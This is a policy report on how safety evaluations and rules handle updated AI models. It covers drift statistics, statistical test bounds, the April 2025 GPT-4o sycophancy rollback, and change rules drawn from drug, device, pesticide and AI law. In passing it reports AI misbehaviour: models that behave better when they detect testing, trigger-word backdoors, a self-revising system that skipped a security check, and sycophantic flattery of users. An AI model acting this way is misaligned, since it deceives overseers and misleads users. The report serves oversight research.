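Two versions of a model can get the same score on a test even when their behavior differs greatly. Suppose each version wrongly answers 20 out of 1,000 harmful requests, with no overlap between the two sets. Both have a failure rate of 2%, but all 20 of version 2's failures are new.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that would reveal this:

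D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind users send, and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it: answer, decline, pass it to a person, or take an action. D is the probability that the next version does something different with the same request. In the example, the versions differ on 40 of the 1,000 requests, so D is 4%, and evaluators know which 40 to read.

D includes changes in both directions, so a high D doesn't mean that version 2 is worse. In the example, 20 requests changed for the better and 20 for the worse. D can also be low when version 2 makes new errors, because it records only the type of outcome. If both versions answer a question about a medicine but version 2 gives the wrong dose, D stays the same. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how large D is for real updates.

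Many models generate text partly at random, so version 1 may respond differently to the same request if it is run twice. Evaluators should first run version 1 twice and see how much its responses vary before comparing them with those of the updated version.

### How many clean tests are enough

Now suppose that version 2 passes every test. How low must its true failure rate be? If the rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that evaluators can't rule out is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

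(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If even one test fails, evaluators need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

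Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many people use the model and how a failure affects them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each made one request a week and 1 in 1,000 requests failed, there would be 500,000 failures a week.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that one result does not predict another, so evaluators may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions than from the 30 questions alone. It also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

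The 3,000 tests that version 1 passed count towards version 2's total only if evaluators have reason to think the update did not change the tested behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments show why they shouldn't assume this.

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is a surrogate for how the model behaves in use. To validate a safety benchmark as a surrogate, researchers would have to study many updates to see whether the ones that improved the score also led to fewer incidents.

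Scores may not predict incidents so reliably. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on tools for repairing fine-tuned models, calls a single safety benchmark an unreliable summary of true safety. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on self-revising systems in which the scores used to accept a revision rose while correctness on an outside check fell.

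The scoring can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Nikkumbh and colleagues compared their automatic checker's scores with the judgments of human readers, who did not know which answers came from the updated model. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team each confirmed that unsafe answers had become more common, but the rise they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the checker's. One of the researchers read a set of answers blind and detected no rise. The checker also flagged answers to harmless questions 5.5 percentage points more often after the update, so it was probably reacting in part to a change of style. The Korean test exaggerated a real problem that the English test did not detect.

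Another weakness of AI tests, which drug trials do not share, is that a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that keeps learning from its users, comes to associate formal wording and systematic probing with tests, and answers those more cautiously than casual questions. Betley and colleagues' models, which misbehaved only after a certain word, do show that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another.

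If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, passing 3,000 tests shows only that it rarely fails in tests, and running 30,000 more would not show how often it fails in ordinary use. Evaluators would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real conversations or look for evidence inside the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a surrogate can fail in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

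- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI begins to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: the release is complete.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: it starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
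- Tuesday 29 April: the earlier version is back for free users, and paying users are due to follow later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes its account of what went wrong.

Automated evaluations of OpenAI's update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

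Another weakness of the trial with users was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, and OpenAI believes that this signal helped make the model too agreeable. The trial therefore rewarded the same fault that the training had introduced.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the problem. Evaluators who test the parts of an update separately could miss such a fault. The drift statistic might not have detected it either, because the new version probably answered much the same requests as the old one, but in a more flattering way.

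The recovery was far quicker than any of the drug withdrawals. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version four days after the release started, whereas FDA took two years to end Avastin's approval for breast cancer after the bad results arrived. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because users could see the fault, OpenAI still had the earlier version, and it agreed that it had to withdraw the update. Even then, the rollback took a day because OpenAI had to keep the service stable while it switched. A developer that plans to rely on rollback should find out beforehand how long it takes.

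Going back to the previous version may not remove a fault, because that version may have it too. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that could rewrite its own instructions. Contaminated test tasks led it to add a rule that skipped a security check. Later versions inherited the rule and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics are good. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

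### Whether outsiders can tell which version was tested

Outsiders may not learn that a model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on what they disclose about changes to those models. Across 29 questions, the companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

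The pattern behind the scores is more informative than the average:

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Explain how customers can stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each general product name points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders match the model they are served to its evaluation | 0 |

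Most of the companies publish serious safety testing, but outsiders can't confirm that the tested model is the one in use. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, but the report doesn't say whether that snapshot produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

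The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later check that the model has not changed.

Outsiders could test the models, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. A customer who suspects that version 2 is less safe than version 1 may therefore hesitate to test it.

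One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked them against the evidence but did not score the companies independently, so small differences in rank mean little. The finding that none of the nine allows a full match is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may still test every update carefully in private.

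Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action when a deployed system changes:

- **Capability:** if the system's abilities shift beyond a set threshold, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous new ability, the developer must carry out a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** if its behaviour on a large set of prompts moves beyond a set threshold, the developer must update the documentation.
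- **Component:** if the developer changes a part of the system around the model, such as its instructions, filters or tools, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

The component trigger covers changes that rules about the model itself can miss. The suggested thresholds are only illustrative, and a developer could keep its model's behavior stable on the reference prompts while it drifts on others. The GPT-4o update would probably have met the drift trigger but perhaps not the capability trigger. If it met only the drift trigger, the developer would have had to revise its documents but not re-evaluate the model.

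### How long outside evaluators get

The running example gives evaluators 30 days to test version 2. Published figures suggest that outside evaluators usually get much less time before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures from developers' and evaluators' reports. The evaluators in this selection are METR, an independent research organization; the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

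| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests allowing at least 20 business days to evaluate a model for most of the gravest risks. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

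These figures need some caution. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only cases where someone published the time, and it ends in April 2026. It covers new models rather than minor updates, which may get less outside testing or none.

More time would help with some kinds of tests more than others. A computer can run 3,000 automated tests quickly, but experts need days or weeks to design new experiments and interpret odd results. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

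Evaluators may also receive a version of the model other than the one released. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier snapshot, so even thorough testing would not have shown what changed between that snapshot and the release.

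## What medicine, device and pesticide rules allow during a review

Outside evaluators often get only about a week with a new model, so a developer may be ready to release an update before they finish testing it. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and pesticides have had to decide what companies may sell in similar circumstances. Their rules are a closer match for version 2 than accelerated approval is, because they mostly cover approved products that a company wants to change or keep selling. Each rule has to specify what the company may sell during the review, who must act to stop sales, and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

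### Changes to an approved drug

Years after FDA approves a tablet, its maker may want to use a new machine, a new bottle or a different supplier. The federal rule on such changes, published as eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), sorts them by their potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that affect safety or effectiveness:

- Major changes have a substantial potential for harm. Examples are a new inactive ingredient or a different sterilization method. The company must wait for FDA's approval, though it can ask for a faster review on public health grounds.
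- Moderate changes include a new type of container that doesn't affect the drug's quality. The company notifies FDA and may start selling 30 days later, unless FDA objects.
- Some moderate changes may take effect as soon as FDA receives the notice. Most of them make the product safer or better controlled, such as an extra quality test or a stronger warning on the label.
- Minor changes, such as using less of a colouring ingredient, go in the next annual report.

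The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. A company can add a quality test immediately, but it must give 30 days' notice to drop one, even when an official standard no longer requires it. An urgent security fix for an AI model resembles adding a test, except that the fix can weaken another safeguard, while an extra test can't make a tablet worse.

The company must also finish its testing before the 30 days begin. Its notice must contain the studies it did and the data they produced, and FDA can stop the sale if anything is missing or if the change belongs in the major category. In the running example, the evaluators need 30 days to produce the data, so the drug rule's 30-day period would start only after they had finished.

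If FDA raises no objection within the 30 days, the company may sell the changed drug while the review continues. If FDA later refuses the change, it "may order" the manufacturer to stop distributing drugs made that way. The refusal doesn't end sales unless FDA also issues that order. The order covers only the changed product, so the company can return to its old process, much as a developer can return to version 1.

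Companies can also agree on tests with FDA before making a manufacturing change. They submit a protocol that names the type of change, the studies they will run and the results that will count as a pass. Once FDA approves the protocol, a later change of that type may move to a less strict category.

### AI medical devices with a change plan

FDA has taken this idea further for medical devices that use AI. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe future updates when it first applies to sell the device. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again for each one. The plan has three parts:

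1. The description of modifications lists each planned change.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a law firm's note on FDA's parallel draft for all devices, adds that the pass criteria must be fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

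Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on new X-rays of adults from the same kinds of machine. The protocol requires a test on 2,000 X-rays that the developers have never seen, half of which show pneumonia. To pass, a new version must catch at least 92% of the pneumonia cases and correctly identify at least 88% of the X-rays without it.

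The company retrains the software on images from four more hospitals. The new version catches 940 of the 1,000 cases and clears 900 of the 1,000 healthy patients, so the company can release it that day. If it had caught only 910 cases, the company would have had to keep the old version in use. FDA would not need to act in either case.

Next, the company adds X-rays of children so that children's hospitals can use the product. This retraining falls outside the plan, which covers only adults, and a good score on the adult test is not evidence that the model works on children. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new patient populations among the changes that don't suit such plans. The company would have to apply to FDA, and hospitals would keep using the adult version during the review.

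Both outcomes depend on a narrow plan. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that FDA wants the plan to cover only a few specific changes that the company can test. The developer of a pneumonia detector can write such a plan because the software has one task and the right answers are known. The developer of a general assistant would struggle to describe its next update this precisely, let alone choose a test that covers everything users might ask.

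A plan also leaves the company to judge its own results, and a version that falls short of the standard can pass by chance. A version with a true detection rate of 91% has about a 15% chance of reaching 92% in a test of 1,000 cases. If the company tries five such versions, each on fresh X-rays, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the company report its failures.

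The drug rule and the device plan can both shorten or remove the wait for FDA, but both require the company to finish its own tests before release.

### Conditional authorization in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets out the EU's counterpart to accelerated approval, which lets the EU authorize a drug for an unmet medical need before the clinical data are complete. The drug's benefits must already appear to outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the drug immediately must outweigh the risk of allowing its use while those data are still missing.

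The authorization still lasts one year, according to EUPATI, which trains patients in how drug development works. To keep the drug on sale, the company must apply for renewal at least six months before the year ends and report on its progress with the studies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency then has 90 days to give its opinion. If the company applies at the deadline, that leaves the European Commission about three months to decide.

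Unlike accelerated approval in the US, this authorization lapses automatically if the company does nothing. But if the company applies on time and the Commission is late, the authorization stays valid until the Commission decides. The regulation's stated rationale is that a drug should leave the market only for public health reasons.

The lapse rule is less strict for a company that applies on time but has little to report. The committee can recommend new deadlines for the studies, so a late trial need not end the authorization. Each year, the company must still account for its progress and the committee must publish an opinion. The package leaflet must also tell patients that the authorization is conditional. FDA rejected the label "conditional" for its own scheme in 1992.

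### Pesticides whose renewal is late

The EU approves the active substance in a pesticide for at most ten years, and renews it for at most 15. Companies must apply for renewal three years before the approval expires, which should leave enough time for the review. If the review is late for reasons beyond the company's control, the Commission must extend the approval long enough to finish the review.

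Extensions have become common. PAN Europe's *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend* counts 136 in 2021 alone, covering some 30% of the approved substances. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides and was a party to one of the court cases described below. The fungicide boscalid shows how such extensions add up, according to General Court's *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025):

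- August 2008: the EU approves boscalid for ten years.
- June 2015: the manufacturer applies for renewal.
- June 2018: the Commission grants a one-year extension, a month before the approval runs out.
- November 2018: Slovakia and France, which are handling the first assessment, publish their draft report.
- August 2019: the European Food Safety Authority asks the company for more information on 122 points. It replies the next month.
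- 2019 to 2022: the Commission grants four more extensions of a year each.
- May 2023: a sixth extension runs to April 2026.

By then, the ten-year approval had been extended to almost 18 years. The regulation that granted the fifth extension gave 50 substances the same extra year, without explaining why each needed exactly that long.

Three environmental groups challenged extensions of the approvals for the pesticides boscalid, dimoxystrobin and glyphosate, and on 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in favour of all three groups. It held that an extension is a temporary exception, which the Commission may not grant automatically or systematically. The Commission must work out how much time each review still needs and extend the approval by exactly that much, taking earlier extensions into account. An approval may not run far beyond its original length, because that would defeat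 the purpose of regular reviews.

The General Court saw a flaw in the Commission's argument that its one-year extensions were more cautious than a single long one. If each extension is judged alone, the fifth is treated like the first, and nobody has to justify their total length.

In *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), the glyphosate case, the General Court also ruled that a delay is not necessarily beyond a company's control just because another party, such as a national authority, contributed to it. The Commission had treated such delays as beyond the company's control. A company can meet every deadline and still cause a delay by sending inadequate data, so the Commission must check what part the company played, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to cause the delay.

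In the earlier model of a sponsor's incentives, a pesticide company gains almost nothing from a prompt renewal decision, because it sells much the same product before and after. Without a penalty, any chance of refusal therefore makes delay profitable. PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) reports that one of the Commission's representatives argued in court that industry has no interest in sending incomplete files and slowing the process. The model suggests otherwise, though it can't show how often companies act on the incentive. PAN Europe also blames the delays on national authorities that hire too few staff.

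The rulings had limited effect on the approvals themselves. The court annulled the Commission's refusals to review its extensions, not the extensions themselves (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Plant protection products*, 2025). The disputed boscalid extension had expired more than two years earlier, and the EU had already renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033 and refused to renew dimoxystrobin's. The Commission had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law but appears not to have done so, and PAN Europe was still relying on the dimoxystrobin ruling in May 2026. The group complained that the Commission was by then again proposing extensions for many substances, now with a justification for each.

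The EU may soon reduce late renewals by requiring fewer renewals. In September 2026, member states backed unlimited approval for low-risk substances and, for most others, terms of 15 years for a first approval and 25 for later ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The European Parliament will not vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), and 52 medical and scientific bodies have asked for an independent assessment of the plan first.

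### Who waits, and who pays for the wait

The table compares the rules. "New version" means the changed product and "old version" the one already approved.

| Rule | What the company may sell during the review | Who must act to stop it | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug, major change | Old version | Nobody; the new version needs approval first | New version stays off the market |
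| US drug, moderate change with 30 days' notice | Old version for 30 days, then also the new one | FDA, by objecting within 30 days or by refusing the change later and ordering a stop | Sales of the new version may begin after 30 days |
| US drug, moderate change with immediate effect | Either version at once | FDA, by refusing the change and ordering a stop | New version stays on sale |
| US drug, minor change | Either version; there is no advance review | FDA, after the fact | New version stays on sale |
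| AI device, change within the plan | New version once it passes the agreed tests | The company, if a test fails | No effect; FDA gave permission in advance |
| AI device, change that needs a new application | Old version | Nobody; the new version needs permission first | New version stays off the market |
| EU conditional authorization, renewal requested on time | The authorized drug | The Commission, by refusing renewal | Drug stays on sale |
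| EU pesticide, renewal late | The approved substance, if the Commission extends its approval | The Commission, by refusing renewal or not extending | Approval expires |

Two factors explain most of the differences: how much harm the change could do, and whom a delay would hurt. The potential harm determines whether a US drug maker must wait for approval, give notice or merely report the change. When a drug maker has to wait for approval of a new process, patients still get the old tablets, so the delay mostly hurts the company. A renewal has no older version to fall back on, so if a conditional authorization lapsed because the Commission was slow, patients would lose a drug that nobody had found to be harmful.

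Version 2 is like the changed tablet, because users can usually keep using version 1 while they wait. So the argument for letting a product stay on sale when the regulator is late supports version 1, not version 2.

Pesticides are a difficult case because either decision by the Commission harms someone. If the approval lapses, companies and farmers lose a product through no fault of their own. If it continues, people and wildlife remain exposed to a substance whose review is overdue. The approval ends if the Commission does nothing, which makes the rule stricter than the one for conditional drugs. But the Commission grants extensions in batches, without companies having to ask, and a strict default achieves little if the regulator can waive it without consequences for itself.

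FDA's 30-day rule carries the opposite risk, since a busy office may let a poor change through. That risk is tolerable partly because FDA can easily block a sale within the 30 days, just by telling the company that the change needs prior approval or that data are missing. Withdrawing an accelerated approval from an unwilling sponsor is much harder.

### Why a tablet is easier to compare than a model

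The drug rule works because chemists know a lot about what makes two tablets equivalent. They can measure the active ingredient, look for impurities and check how much of the drug reaches the blood. If the results match, the new tablet should do what the old one did, and the company does not have to repeat the trials that showed the drug works. No similar set of measurements exists for a general AI model.

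The categories are also harder to apply to AI updates. A drug maker knows in advance that a new sterilization step is riskier than a paler dye, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that an AI developer has no such simple guide. A developer that had to label an update major, moderate or minor before testing it would often be guessing, and would have a commercial reason to choose too low a category.

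Some updates may be too extensive for a rule about changes to cover. For certain drug applications that rely partly on other companies' studies, the eCFR bars a company from presenting a different active ingredient as a change to the approved drug, so the company must file a new application. A developer that trains a successor model from scratch and sells it under the old name has arguably made a similar substitution.

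## What current rules require when an AI model changes

While a drug maker can look up which category a change to a tablet belongs to, an AI developer that changes a model has to consult an EU statute, an EU code of practice, several US state laws, its customers' contracts and its own policies. These sources differ on how large a change must be before anyone has to re-evaluate the model, and only some of them specify which version may run during the re-evaluation.

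### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment covering accuracy, robustness, data, documentation and human oversight.

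These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. A change to a system already on the market or in service counts if it meets both of these conditions:

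- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, because the law treats it as a new system. Version 2 therefore can't be used until it is assessed, while version 1 keeps its assessment and can stay in use. The wait may be short, because providers of hiring tools assess their own systems and the Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets a company skip tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

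For systems that keep learning while in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. FDA's change plans for medical devices use the same idea. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. Covering many future updates in the first assessment means more work at the start but fewer assessments later.

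CERRE applies the definition to an example in which a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the original vendor about the changes.

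Four smaller changes to the same software are harder to classify:

| Change | Why it is unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its job openings | The purpose is similar, but the tool now affects a broader group of people |
| HR retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | This is routine, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | No code or training data changes, but different people reach the shortlist |
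| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer one | Accuracy changes significantly, but the first assessment may have anticipated the swap |

The last of these is closest to version 2 in the running example. Suppose the vendor's first assessment included "we may upgrade the underlying model". The vendor would have foreseen the swap but not its effects, and if that were enough, almost no upgrade would need a new assessment. On CERRE's reading, a planned change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so the vendor would have had to state in advance how accurate the upgraded tool must be, and for which groups of applicants.

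The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026. CERRE wants them to list examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and to keep routine updates outside the definition so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. It also suggests, more tentatively, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change. Without this check, a provider could make 20 updates that each lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, reducing it by two points in total, and never need a new assessment.

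An update can also work as intended and still disrupt other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one tool to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward monitor uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The vendor of the first tool recalibrates it under a change plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The monitor may now sound too many alarms or too few, because its developer tested it with the old estimates. The monitor itself has not changed, and it is not clear that either system has undergone a substantial modification.

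### Live tests of an update

Developers often test an update on some users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, they give version 2 to randomly chosen users and compare the results with those of version 1. For the users who get version 2, this is interim deployment, even if the developer calls it something else.

The AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits real-world tests of high-risk systems if the provider has a testing plan, registers the test, accepts oversight by the authorities and obtains the participants' informed consent. CERRE found no equivalent route for general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether an A/B test of a new chatbot version counts as development, which the Act exempts, or as deployment, which triggers all the provider's duties.

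### The EU code for the most capable models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the models behind general assistants. Developers of the most capable models can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers very large-scale risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

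Before release, a company that follows the code writes a Model Report. In it, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Possible causes include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results.

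What may run in the meantime depends on the reason for the update:

- If the company has deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new report and the full risk assessment behind it before it releases the change.
- If the company has learned something new about a model already in use, it should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The model can stay in service unless the company finds the risks unacceptable, in which case it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

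The code separates the two problems set out at the start of the report, an updated model and new doubts about an unchanged one. It is clearer about updated models than any other current AI rule. Version 1 stays in use while version 2 waits to be assessed. The company may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so assessing a small update need not take as long as assessing a new model.

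However, the duty begins only when the company has reason to think that a change matters. If the code had existed in April 2025, OpenAI could have concluded that its GPT-4o update, which it expected to be subtle, needed no new assessment. Sycophancy also isn't clearly one of the main risks the code covers, although the code does direct companies to consider public mental health.

The code also sets deadlines for informing the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

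- The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day of release, and to an updated report within five business days of confirming it.
- It may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report at once. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but not the full test results.
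- For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model qualifies for the lighter treatment described below.

The extension applies only to the paperwork, and the company must still finish the assessment before release. But the AI Office may have to wait three weeks for the full results while the public is already using version 2. Even a punctual company can wait until the day of release to send its report, and the code has no step for the AI Office to approve the model. Companies must normally involve independent evaluators, but they can go ahead without them if an early search finds nobody qualified and they allow for the extra uncertainty.

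### Lighter treatment for similar models

A company can skip some of this work if version 2 is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code sets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of its general and dangerous capabilities. The company can ignore negligible differences, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
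- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the company does not need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary of the report.

These conditions suit a smaller or cheaper version of an old model better than they suit an ordinary update. An update that makes a model more capable will often fail the second condition. An update that weakens the model's refusals without adding capability could pass it, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that harmless training data can have that effect. Such an update should fail the third condition, but only if the company knows about the change, and a company that tests its safeguards less thoroughly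 will know of fewer differences.

If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This provision does not take the newer model off the market during that time. In effect, the newer model has a provisional authorization that lasts six months, which is long for a product that the developer may replace sooner.

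### What the Commission can enforce

A company can decline to follow the code but must still comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

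The code itself contains no automatic lapse. If a company releases version 2 without finishing its assessment, the Commission has to notice and then act, much as FDA has to act to end an accelerated approval. It needs enough staff to do this. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

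### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though senators have proposed letting the government block models or requiring 45 days' access to them. The federal government's testing framework is voluntary and unpublished. The binding rules for the most capable models come from the states.

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so an update can bring a model under the law. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it.

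A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This duty is already in effect, according to the National Law Review's guide to the law. If the developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, the report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

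The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a report. It can revise that explanation, but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework. The law therefore appears to let a developer narrow its definition and release an update that no longer meets it before publishing the new definition.

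Version 2 may run as soon as the report is online. Neither California nor New York requires any specific test, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A large California developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or follow its own framework. If that framework calls for only light testing of updates, the developer can do that testing, publish a summary and release version 2 the same day.

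The law allows testing before release, because giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A developer might argue that this exemption also covers a live trial with ordinary users.

California's law is also limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to create certain weapons, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. An update that led a model to give dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time would fall outside this definition, however many patients it harmed.

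New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same requirements for frameworks and reports. But it allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious incidents, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets regulators write rules on how the law applies, so they may be able to decide what counts as a substantial modification without another statute.

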